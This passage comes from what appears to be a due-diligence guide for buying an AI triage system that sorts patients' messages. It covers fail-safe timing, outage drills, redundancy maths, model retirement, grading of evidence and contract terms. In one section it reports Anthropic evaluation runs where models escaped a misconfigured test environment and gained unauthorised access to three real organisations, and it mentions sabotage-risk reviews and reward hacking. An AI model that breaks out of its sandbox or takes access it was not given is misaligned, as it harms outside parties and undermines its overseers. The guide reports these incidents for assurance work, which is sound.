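Remote staff connected quickly, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that it should have waited for them. The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but he points out that this only means a stable stop, which isn't necessarily the least dangerous option. He thinks the car shouldn't have moved until it was clear where everyone nearby was, including anyone underneath. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking streets may have influenced the design.

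Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so a tester who only unplugged components would have missed the danger. To find it, the tester would have had to give the working software misleading data, such as a frontal collision that looked like a side impact. A similar test for the sorter would break the connection to the nurses' screen but leave an empty queue on display, to see whether anyone mistakes the failure for a quiet hour.

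Cruise's staff also failed to act on what their colleagues knew. Two of the remote assistance workers, all contractors in Arizona, later described seeing the impact or the pull-over, but their team reported a "minor collision". Cruise took about two hours to raise the accident to its highest level. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned the response playbook because it was "too manually intensive". An engineer worked out from the car's data that it had dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the accident.

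Over 100 Cruise employees had this information before the company met regulators later that day. The employees at those meetings planned to show the full video and answer questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

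Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify it. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. The company then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 systems and cut 24% of its workforce. The chief executive was among those who left.

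General Motors (GM) had bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it, so GM bore much of this loss seven years after the deal. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. However, Stanford CIS notes that both companies were clients of the law firm and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

Quinn Emanuel also concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators, but it didn't interview any regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports give the most favourable picture possible. The timings are more reliable than the conclusions about intent because they come largely from the car's recorded data.

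### The time budget

A fail-safe works only if detecting the fault, deciding what to do and switching over are all finished before the harm occurs. For the sorter, the limit is the promised 10 minutes, because every message is doubtful when the model has failed.

In a silent failure, the model keeps returning labels but the labels are wrong. The target's staff take 10 minutes to detect this, 20 to reach someone who can authorise the switch and 10 to make it, a total of 40 minutes. During the busiest part of the day, about 365 messages would arrive in that time, three or four of them emergencies, and a nurse would still have to read them.

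Making one step faster isn't enough, because detection alone takes the full 10 minutes. The system could instead send itself a test message whose correct label is known every minute, and switch automatically after two wrong or missing answers in a row.

| Step | People decide | Automatic switch |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decide to switch | 20 minutes | None |
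| Switch over | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 40 minutes | 3 minutes |

The automatic switch would leave 7 minutes for a nurse to open the message. But if a healthy system got 1 test message in 1,000 wrong, switching after a single error would cause about 526 needless switches a year. Waiting for two errors in a row would cut that to about one every two years if the errors were independent. A two-minute network problem would cause two errors together, so the real number would be higher.

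Partial failures take much longer to detect than complete ones. If a new version missed 10% of emergencies, test messages sent once a minute would take 10 minutes on average to reveal the first error and about 110 minutes to reveal two in a row. The buyer should ask for detection times for both kinds of failure, because an automatic switch that handles an outage well may not respond when a new version is merely worse than the last.

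OpenAI's rule for its research workloads, which allows 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 to assess it, also limits only part of the total response time. According to OpenAI, the first 30 minutes begin when its monitoring system surfaces the activity, so any time before that doesn't count. The rule doesn't limit how long the pause itself may take.

Monitoring can't detect problems in workloads it doesn't cover. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before it expanded monitoring in August. Wider coverage requires more computing, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

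OpenAI can treat a stopped experiment as safe. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each workload before allowing it to resume, and many were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI lost time and money, but a hospital can't leave its patients' messages unread for weeks while engineers investigate.

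### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Taking an hour to stop a system would be far too long in automated trading. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

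Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones for the market. The software still contained an old function, called Power Peg, that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.

In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

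Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC considered the emails an opportunity to fix the problem before trading began.

Senior staff saw unusually large holdings building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but reaching it didn't stop new orders. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have reacted in time, but an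 automatic limit could have stopped most of the trading. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group.

Engineers then tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made the failure worse by activating Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect the system from the market.

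The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't broadly review whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other causes. A buyer who finds a similar incident in a target's records should ask which other systems the target checked afterwards.

The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's parent combined with another trading firm in July 2013, and the SEC issued its order three months later.

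The sorter's maker can't lose money this fast, but it could make the same mistake with a restored version. The old version might depend on a form hospitals no longer use or a model the supplier has withdrawn. The buyer should ask the target to restore the previous version in the test environment and repeat the safety tests on it, so that the target finds out before an emergency whether that version still works.

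### Enough people to take over

Even if the switch to manual review takes only three minutes, patients can still be left waiting if too few people are available to read their messages. When the model is down, nurses must read every message instead of 3% of them. In the busiest hour, that is about 548 messages. At 6 minutes per message, reading them would take at least 55 nurses.

The three nurses who can handle the normal queue would still have about 518 messages waiting after an hour, and would need another 17 hours to clear them even if no new messages arrived. The target's promise of "human review during outages" would be true, but it would do little to protect patients.

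The target can reduce the work by changing what the nurses do. The table uses invented figures for a quick reading and for a word list that selects 15% of messages.

| Fallback in the busiest hour | Messages | Minutes each | Nurses needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses handle every message fully | 548 | 6 | 55 |
| Nurses skim every message for emergencies | 548 | 1 | 10 |
| A word list selects messages for nurses | 82 | 6 | 9 |

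Each of these ways to save time can miss emergencies. A nurse who skims a long message may miss the numb arm mentioned in its last line. If the word list finds only 80% of emergencies, about one an hour will be among the messages that wait. The target should cover these error rates too, because the fallback is part of the system that the safety case describes.

The buyer should also find out where the extra nurses would come from. Covering the full workload would take one extra nurse per hospital if it were spread over 55 hospitals, which may be manageable, but five or six per hospital if it were spread over ten. Hospitals can't easily lend each other nurses during an outage, because they all lose the sorter at the same time.

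### Checks that fail together

Many companies protect a product with a second check, but the two checks often miss the same cases. For example, the sorter and a nurse might both misread a badly written message.

Reliability engineers estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. If each check fails with probability *q*, and a share β of its failures have a cause that also defeats the other check, the chance that both fail is approximately:

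β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the chance that both checks fail is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%, compared with 1% if the checks were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
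| All | 10% |

A third check would help little if the same causes defeated it too. With β at 20%, it would lower the chance of a complete miss only from 2.6% to about 2.1%, because the 2% from shared causes would remain. The target would do better to spend its money on a check that works differently.

The buyer can estimate β by giving both checks the same difficult emergencies. Suppose each check misses 100 out of 1,000. If both miss about 10 of the same emergencies, their failures look independent. If both miss about 26 of the same ones, that would suggest a fifth of each check's failures share a cause with the other's. The estimate applies only to messages like those in the test.

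A seller may offer a second model from the same supplier as a backup. The two models may have learned from similar examples and so misread the same messages. They may also run in the same data centre and depend on the same login service, account and contract. Suppose each model is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year, and half of that downtime affects both at once. The sorter would then have no working model for a total of more than 4 hours a year. With a backup from a different supplier and a 5% overlap in downtime, the total would be about 26 minutes.

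Different suppliers can still depend on the same software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Any backup computer that received the same update could have crashed along with the main one. For the sorter, the buyer should draw a diagram of the main system, the backup and the alarm, and mark everything that any two of them share. If the alarm runs on the same server as the sorter, one crash could stop the sorting without setting off the alarm.

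### Losing the underlying model

The sorter's maker can't repair the model it rents, so it has to plan for losing access. The simplest case is a brief outage. A supplier may also suspend a model or a customer's account, and the customer may not know when service will return. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 shows that even companies building on a prominent model need such a plan.

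The realistic fallback depends on how long the system is unavailable. Hospitals might find extra nurses for an hour, but handling a full day's 5,479 messages would take nurses about 548 hours, or 68 eight-hour shifts. A hospital group is unlikely to keep that many nurses in reserve.

| Model unavailable for | A realistic fallback | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Hold messages very briefly, then send them to staff | An automatic switch and a time limit on holding |
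| Hours | A word list, with nurses skimming the rest | A tested list and nurses on call |
| Days or weeks | A model from another supplier | Test results, permission to share patients' messages, and a working connection |

The buyer should ask whether the second model has passed the same tests as the first. The target's instructions may suit only the model they were written for, and the two models' confidence scores may mean different things. A cut-off that sends 3% of messages to nurses with one model might send 1% or 12% with the other. Switching to an untested model, even for a week, would end the outage but leave the error rate unknown.

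### Tests the buyer can run

Like the escalation drill, these tests use the test environment and invented patients. The target's engineers operate the system while the buyer watches. The buyer chooses the faults and the time, and doesn't reveal either to the responders in advance.

Fault injection tests a fail-safe by causing a failure on purpose to see what the rest of the system does. The faults should include wrong and late answers, because these are usually harder to detect than a complete loss of connection.

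| Fault | What the buyer checks |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't answer | How soon staff receive the first unsorted message |
| The model takes 90 seconds to answer | Whether the system keeps waiting or switches |
| The model labels everything routine | Whether anyone notices without a complaint from a hospital |
| The answer arrives in an unexpected format | Whether the message goes to a nurse or receives a default label |
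| The nurses' screen stops updating | Whether an empty queue looks like a quiet hour |
| The backup fails too | Whether patients see a phone number to call |

Next, the target's engineers should cut the supplier's connection during a simulated busiest hour, with 548 messages and the number of nurses the target would really have. They should measure the time from the first affected message until a nurse reads it. Stopping the clock when the engineer's screen shows "backup active" would leave out the time the patient is still waiting.

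The engineers should then restore the connection, because this can also cause problems. The sorter may receive hundreds of delayed messages at once, process some twice or lose those that arrived during the switch. The buyer should compare the messages sent with the messages that someone read. Even one missing message is a serious finding, because it could be an emergency that the sorter never processed and no nurse read.

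A single success is weak evidence that the switch is reliable. After ten successful switches in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. After 60, the upper bound falls to about 5%. The target can automate most of these repetitions, but the tests that involve nurses will need people.

The buyer should ask when someone last used the stop control, and should see the record. A control that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. If a fault disables it once every five years on average, and the target tests it once a year, it will be out of order about 10% of the time. Monthly tests would cut this to less than 1%. These figures are the yearly rate of faults multiplied by half the time between tests, in years. They assume that each test finds any fault and that the target repairs it at once.

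The record should also name the person who used the control. The buyer should ask that person to use it again in the test environment, from home and with their ordinary equipment. Their password may have expired, or the stop page may need the same login service that has just failed. If the only person who knows how to stop the sorter plans to leave after the sale, the target should have someone else run the next drill before closing.

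## Checking that the evidence describes the system being bought

A drill in the test environment shows how the copy installed there behaves, but hospitals may be using something different. A company's test report can have the same weakness, even if the company tested carefully and reported the results honestly. Its engineers may have changed the model or the settings since the test, the real patients may differ from those in the test, or the test environment may not have been what the testers believed it was.

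### A misdescribed test environment

Anthropic discovered an error of the last kind in July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company was measuring its models' hacking skills, partly in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines could reach the internet, and neither company had noticed. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

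The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for roughly three months, as the consultant Brinsa (2026) points out in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*.

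Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped find the problem sooner. If a test report describes an environment as isolated, a buyer can check this by watching an engineer try to open an outside website from the test machine. This takes minutes, whereas relying on the network diagram again would repeat the original mistake.

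Anthropic also deliberately ran the models without the public product's usual filters and monitoring, to measure what the models could do by themselves. The incidents therefore don't give a failure rate for the public product. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but these runs didn't test that claim.

### Matching each report to the live system

Obhan and Chimni recommend that every AI deal begin with a map of what the buyer is paying for, which may depend on code, training data, customers' feedback, other companies' models and the people who understand how these work together. To judge safety evidence, the buyer also needs dates and settings. Its machine-learning engineer can collect them in five steps:

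1. Record the live system. The target's engineer exports the settings from production while the buyer watches: the supplier's model and version, the instructions to it, the filters, the confidence cut-off, the limit on message length, and any hospital with its own settings.
2. Record the same settings for each test. If the report omits one, dated copies of the code may contain it. Otherwise, write "unknown".
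3. Compare the two lists, and ask whether each difference could change the result.
4. Mark which evidence still applies, which needs repair and which has expired.
5. Run part of the old test again on the live version. Models sometimes give different answers to the same message, so the engineer should first run the test twice on one version to see how much the labels normally vary. If they vary much more between the old report and the live system, the report describes another system, even if the settings appear to match.

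For the message sorter, the comparison might look like this:

| Setting | Red-team exercise, April | Test with 600 emergencies, July | Live system, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 |
| Instructions to the model | Edition 11 | Edition 14 | Edition 14 |
| Confidence needed to skip the nurse | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Filter for planted instructions | On | On | Off at two hospitals |
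| Patients | Invented | Adult outpatients | Adult outpatients, plus surgical patients at one hospital |

In this example, the target lowered the cut-off in September because the nurses had too many messages. The July test used the right model and instructions, but its result no longer applies as it stands. Suppose the testers counted an emergency as handled correctly if it went to a nurse, and 60 of the 600 emergencies went to one. With the live cut-off, only 20 would go to a nurse, and the sorter would label the other 40 itself. Those 40 are among the emergencies the model was least sure about. If it labelled four of them as routine, the result would be 4 misses in 600 instead of none. At that rate, the sorter would miss about 133 emergencies a year, against a limit of 20.

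If the target saved the model's label and confidence for each message, an engineer can recalculate the result without running a new test. Other evidence needs more work, or none:

| Evidence | Mark | Reason or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 600 emergencies | Needs repair | Recalculate with the 90% cut-off |
| Attacks that failed in April | Expired | Try new attacks on version 2 |
| Weaknesses found in April | Treat as open | Retest each one on version 2 |
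| Nurses' waiting times before September | Still applies | Nurses had more messages then, provided that staffing hasn't fallen since |
| Outage drill | Still applies | The software that switches to manual review hasn't changed |

The two entries from April differ because changing the model can easily create a weakness but doesn't reliably remove one. A seller who wants to discard an old finding should show that it no longer occurs.

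The filter needs its own test at each hospital, because a safeguard can be off on one route through a system without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled a filter and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

Outside reviewers also have to match evidence to versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic revised the report between February and March 2026, and METR (2026) published a separate review of each version, with an appendix explaining how the reviews differed. METR said it would issue another review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. It made a similar commitment in May for its review of Anthropic's risk report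 on automated research.

For an earlier review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its assessment was likely to depend on. A buyer could write a one-page version with statements such as "No hospital has its own cut-off" and "Every filter is on for every customer". The engineer who can check each statement should sign and date it.

The comparison should include sales material as well as technical documents. Brinsa notes that US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and that words such as "isolated" or "monitored" in a sales presentation can be testable claims. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that eight American states have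 separately sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. No court has yet tested those allegations. If the target's website promises that a nurse sees every doubtful message within 10 minutes, the buyer should check that promise against the queue's records before becoming responsible for it.

### When the sale changes the system

Evidence that matches a product at signing can stop matching it if the vendor is later sold. OpenAI, for example, planned to cut off the coding tool Cursor because of its new owner, SpaceX. OpenAI said its experience with Elon Musk's other companies meant it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, though it praised Cursor's team and product. It gave the longest notice in the contract, which left 76 days before the cutoff, and said it wouldn't provide future models in the meantime.

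Cursor could have survived losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said they served 5% of its customers, and Anthropic promised to keep supplying its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). The message sorter has only one supplier, so a similar withdrawal would affect every message.

European law offers little protection to a customer whose provider withdraws. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers only when they are the ones leaving.

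OpenAI let the November deadline pass and reached a new agreement with SpaceX in December, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams. Reuters notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms, so other buyers can't tell what SpaceX paid to keep the models.

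Cursor kept its access throughout, but the product still changed. It added SpaceX's Grok 4.5 in July, before the purchase closed, and gained OpenAI's newer models in December. A buyer who tested it in June would need new evidence for both.

A schedule of 76 days would be tight for the sorter. Collecting 2,995 new emergencies takes about eight weeks, which would leave less than three weeks to test another model, fix its faults and test it again. The buyer should therefore read the supplier's change-of-control terms early and find out before closing whether a second model can pass the tests.

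The buyer's own plans, like a supplier's decisions, can make evidence invalid. The buyer may want to replace the rented model with its own, move the software to other computers or merge two teams of nurses. The buyer's team should mark which evidence each plan would invalidate, as it did for the changes the target had already made.

### When the supplier retires the model

Suppliers also routinely withdraw models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its usual six months' notice for these models. After 11 December, software that still calls one of them receives an error. The GPT-5 version on the list dates from August 2025, so a product built on it at release would have had 16 months before it needed another model. Versions that customers fine-tuned on their own examples stop working the same day.

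A supplier can replace a model without causing an error that would alert the customer. From 1 December, Google planned to send requests for two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to newer ones automatically, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A customer's software would keep working, but its answers, speed and cost would change. If the target's log recorded only the model it had asked for, the log would still show the old name. The buyer should ask for the supplier's notices and, if the supplier returns the model's name with each answer, check that name too.

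A supplier can retire a model from its public app and from its service to other companies on different dates. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the last day for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and said it would generally retire models two generations back. Yet at the start of December, the older GPT-5.5 had no shutdown date for software developers. The buyer therefore can't use a news story about ChatGPT to determine when the target must replace its model.

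Cost may influence the choice of a replacement. OpenAI's recommended successor to GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a customer sends and 2.5 times as much for the model's answers. TecAdmin suggests that customers with high-volume work such as classification first try a cheaper model, which may be "good enough". Sorting patients' messages is that kind of work, but a cheaper model would have to meet the target to count as good enough.

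In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. The sorter's safety case should list the model's retirement as one. Replacing the model doesn't require the target to rewrite everything:

| Part of the safety case | What to do after a change of model |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim and acceptance criterion | Keep, unless the product's use also changes |
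| System description and hazard log | Update, and look for new hazards, such as messages the new model refuses to process |
| Missed emergencies | Repeat all the tests, including those for each group of patients |
| Urgent messages | Keep the hospitals' reading times, but check whether the new model labels more messages urgent |
| The nurse's queue | Choose a new cut-off and recalculate the number of nurses |
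| Outages | Repeat the drill, because the new model may fail in other ways |
| Tests before release | Check the records to confirm that the new model passed before it sorted any patient's message |
| Red team | Retest old findings and look for new attacks |
| Residual risk | Obtain a new signature |

Six months should be enough for this work if the target begins at once. If it waits until ten days before the shutdown, only about 550 new emergencies will arrive in time, fewer than in its original test. The buyer should compare the retirement date with the closing date, because if closing is long delayed, the buyer could end up with a product whose safety case has just expired.

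The test records can also disappear. OpenAI was due to retire its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, on 30 November 2026. A target that kept results there should be able to show the buyer a copy.

### Tracing one hazard

A control can fail in practice even when the settings match. To check for this, the buyer can trace one serious hazard from the log through the design, the test and the alarm to a real incident.

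Consider the red-team finding that the sorter reads only the first 4,000 characters of a message. Suppose the target has since added a rule that sends longer messages to a nurse, and has marked the hazard "closed". The trace might produce this:

| Link | What the target recorded | What the buyer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Long messages go to a nurse, so the hazard is closed | The entry names no test |
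| Design | The rule applies above 4,000 characters | Other software shortens each message to 4,000 characters first, so the rule never applies |
| Test | All 50 long messages reached the nurse | The engineer sent them directly to the rule, skipping the software that shortens them |
| Alarm | Staff receive a warning if a long message waits over 10 minutes | No long message enters the queue, so the alarm can't sound |
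| Incident | None | In August, a hospital reported chest pain that the sorter missed at the end of a long message. Support staff recorded a user error |

The target's records all agree with one another, but the hazard is still unresolved. A buyer who read only the log, the test report and the alarm settings would probably have accepted the repair.

The buyer should also work backwards from a few support tickets to the hazard log. Starting from the log tests only the hazards the target has already listed, while a ticket may reveal one it missed. A day or two should be enough to trace the three worst hazards and five tickets.

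Conversations can speed up the search. Suppose the buyer asks an engineer, a support worker and a hospital nurse what happens to very long messages. The engineer says they go to a nurse. The support worker remembers a complaint about a long message, and the nurse hasn't seen one for months. All three may be honest, since the engineer knows the design, the support worker knows the complaints and the nurse knows what appears on her screen.

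Agreement between the people interviewed is weaker evidence if they all learned the answer from the same manual. The buyer should ask each person for the most recent example and its date, then find the message. If the accounts conflict, the buyer should rely on the record of what happened to that message. The buyer needs the target's consent to speak to customers, but it should choose the hospitals from the logs because the seller's list of references will favour satisfied customers.

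### What outside assurance can add

A seller may offer an outside audit or a certificate in place of some of this work. Its value depends on what the assessor could see, who chose and paid them, whether they could publish unfavorable findings, and whether they examined this product.

Anthropic has given METR the deepest access announced so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

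Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what they conceal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. Doubts about independence remain because AI companies choose who reviews them, as CNA notes, and Anthropic decides what falls into the categories it may redact, as Neely points out.

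If the message sorter ran on one of Anthropic's models, METR's work could help the buyer judge the supplier, but it wouldn't show how often the sorter misses a heart attack. METR studies the risks from Anthropic's models and practices, and without customers' data it can't examine how a hospital uses the models.

Other schemes for frontier developers have the same limit. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A buyer could use these levels to ask how thoroughly the model's supplier was audited. Illinois requires outside audits of large frontier developers, but a company that rents its model doesn't fall into that category. An audit of the supplier would at most support the parts of the sorter's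 safety case that rely on the supplier.

Smaller companies are more likely to offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. The company chooses and pays the certifier, whose full audit report normally stays private. The rules for certifiers bar a company from putting the certification mark on a product or using it to imply that a product meets the standard. A certificate can therefore show that the target has a process for assessing risk, but not that the sorter is accurate.

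The buyer should read the certificate's scope and date, since the certificate may cover the engineering office but not the team that runs the nurse's queue. The buyer should also check the vendor's wording, because a company can say its work is "informed by" or "aligned with" a standard without holding a certificate. OpenAI, for example, describes its approach to AI risk as informed by ISO 42001, among other sources, and its security and privacy programme as aligned with ISO 27001.

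An evaluator that the buyer hires to test the live sorter will usually give more useful evidence than any of these, even with less access than METR has. As with the outside red-teamers, the evaluator's fee shouldn't depend on the deal.

### Grading the evidence

The team can then grade the evidence for each claim by how the buyer knows it:

| Grade | Meaning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | The buyer ran or watched the test, with cases it chose | The test may be small, or unlike a busy night |
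| Confirmed | An independent party checked the claim on the live version | The evaluator may have lacked access, or examined a narrower question |
| Documented | Records from the time support it, but nobody outside the target has checked them | The records may describe another version |
| Asserted | Someone at the target says so | There may be nothing behind it |

A demonstration with messages chosen by the seller doesn't count as seen, because the seller can pick ones that work. If the seller offers an ISO 42001 certificate as proof of the sorter's accuracy, that claim is still only asserted. Each entry should include the system's version, because once version 3 is in use, a drill the buyer watched on version 2 is only a record of an older system.

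The grade describes only the source of the evidence, so a test that the buyer watched gets a high grade even if the product failed it. Evidence with a lower grade can also be stronger. For example, an evaluator's analysis of a year of waiting times is better evidence about the nurse's queue than one drill that the buyer watched. The team should therefore write the size and result of each test beside its grade.

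Near the end of the review, the sorter's five claims might have these grades:

| Claim | Best evidence for the live version | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies as routine | The July test, which nobody has yet recalculated for the new cut-off | Documented |
| Staff read urgent messages soon enough | Assurances from the target's sales manager | Asserted |
| A nurse sees each doubtful message within 10 minutes | Waiting times that an outside evaluator took from the logs | Confirmed |
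| Staff receive every message unsorted if the model stops | A drill in which the buyer cut the connection | Seen |
| New versions pass the tests before release | Release records | Documented |

The buyer's best evidence is about outages, which are relatively rare and easy to notice. Its evidence about missed emergencies is weaker, and it has only a sales manager's word about how quickly staff read urgent messages. If the team has a few days left before it reports to the negotiators, it should use them to recalculate the July test and ask two hospitals for their reading times.

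## Turning the findings into price, contract terms and work after closing

The negotiators need a proposal for each finding. Suppose that, by the end of the review, the recalculated July test still shows no emergency labelled routine, and records from two hospitals show that staff read urgent messages within 20 minutes. These results favour the target, but the team still has a list of faults and doubts, and a contract can deal with only some of them.

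### Sorting the findings

Jones Day suggests that a buyer who finds a gap in the evidence adjust the valuation, allocate the risk by contract, make resolving the gap a condition of closing, or resolve it after closing. A buyer sorting safety findings also needs a category for those that should end the deal.

| Group | Test | Example for the message sorter |
|---|---|---|
| End the deal | The main use is unsafe and nobody has a credible repair, or the seller has lied about safety | None so far. A failed test that the seller deleted from the data room would qualify |
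| Fix before closing | Patients would face a serious hazard on the day the buyer takes over, and the target can remove it or stop the use | The sorter ignores the end of long messages. One hospital relies on it overnight with nobody awake to read routine messages |
| Change the price | The cost is fairly certain, and the buyer will have to pay it | The nurse's queue needs another nurse at busy times |
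| Cover by contract | The loss may never happen, is mostly money, and comes from something the seller did or knows more about | The patient whose chest pain the sorter missed in August may sue |
| Leave until after closing | Waiting puts nobody at greater risk | Hospitals use the monthly counts to plan staffing, and nobody has checked the counts |

The team should apply the tests in this order because negotiators tend to treat a hazard as settled once they have agreed a discount for it.

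A discount doesn't protect patients, so it can't make an unsafe use acceptable. It may even delay the repair, because if the seller pays for each injury, the buyer loses less from a missed emergency and has less reason to hurry. Financial terms are suitable only when the risk is already low enough to accept. Every medical product occasionally harms someone, so the companies still have to settle who pays.

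One fault can belong in several groups. The target has to repair the long-message fault before closing, the price may reflect the cost of the repair, and the contract should cover claims from patients the fault has already harmed. The buyer can make the repair a condition of closing, but competition law prevents the buyer from directing the target's engineers.

A one-off cost comes off the price once, but a yearly cost reduces profit every year. Suppose the queue needs one more nurse for the eight busiest hours each day. That is 2,920 hours a year, or about $175,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. If the buyer is paying eight times the target's yearly profit, the extra nurse should lower the price by about $1.4 million.

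### Statements about tests and incidents

A representation is a statement of fact by the seller in the purchase agreement. If it is false, the buyer can claim for the resulting loss. Reed Smith recommends AI-specific representations, including one that the target has carried out and documented red-teaming in proportion to each system's risk and has fixed or disclosed every material finding.

"The sorter is safe" would be a poor representation, because the two sides could argue for years about what it means. A document or a log could prove each of these false:

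- The company has listed every test since January 2025 that measured missed emergencies, including any that it stopped early.
- Nobody who adjusted the system before the July test had seen the test messages.
- The company has listed every report of an emergency labelled routine, whether or not the patient came to harm.
- Every hospital has the same confidence cut-off and the same filters.

Drafting the list is useful even if the buyer never makes a claim, because if the seller refuses to sign the second statement, the buyer has probably learned something about the July test.

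Sellers usually try to narrow these representations. Adding "to the seller's knowledge" means the buyer must prove what the seller knew, and adding "material" excludes faults that seem minor. Most representations also expire after an agreed time, and the buyer must show a loss as well as a false statement.

The seller lists exceptions in disclosure schedules. Reed Smith advises buyers to require the schedules to cover unexplained model behaviour, red-team findings, safety incidents, repairs, and cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Because listing a finding usually protects the seller from a claim over it, the buyer needs a separate promise of payment for any serious finding. The contract should also provide that an entry added after signing doesn't cancel the buyer's claim or its right to withdraw.

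### Indemnities and escrow

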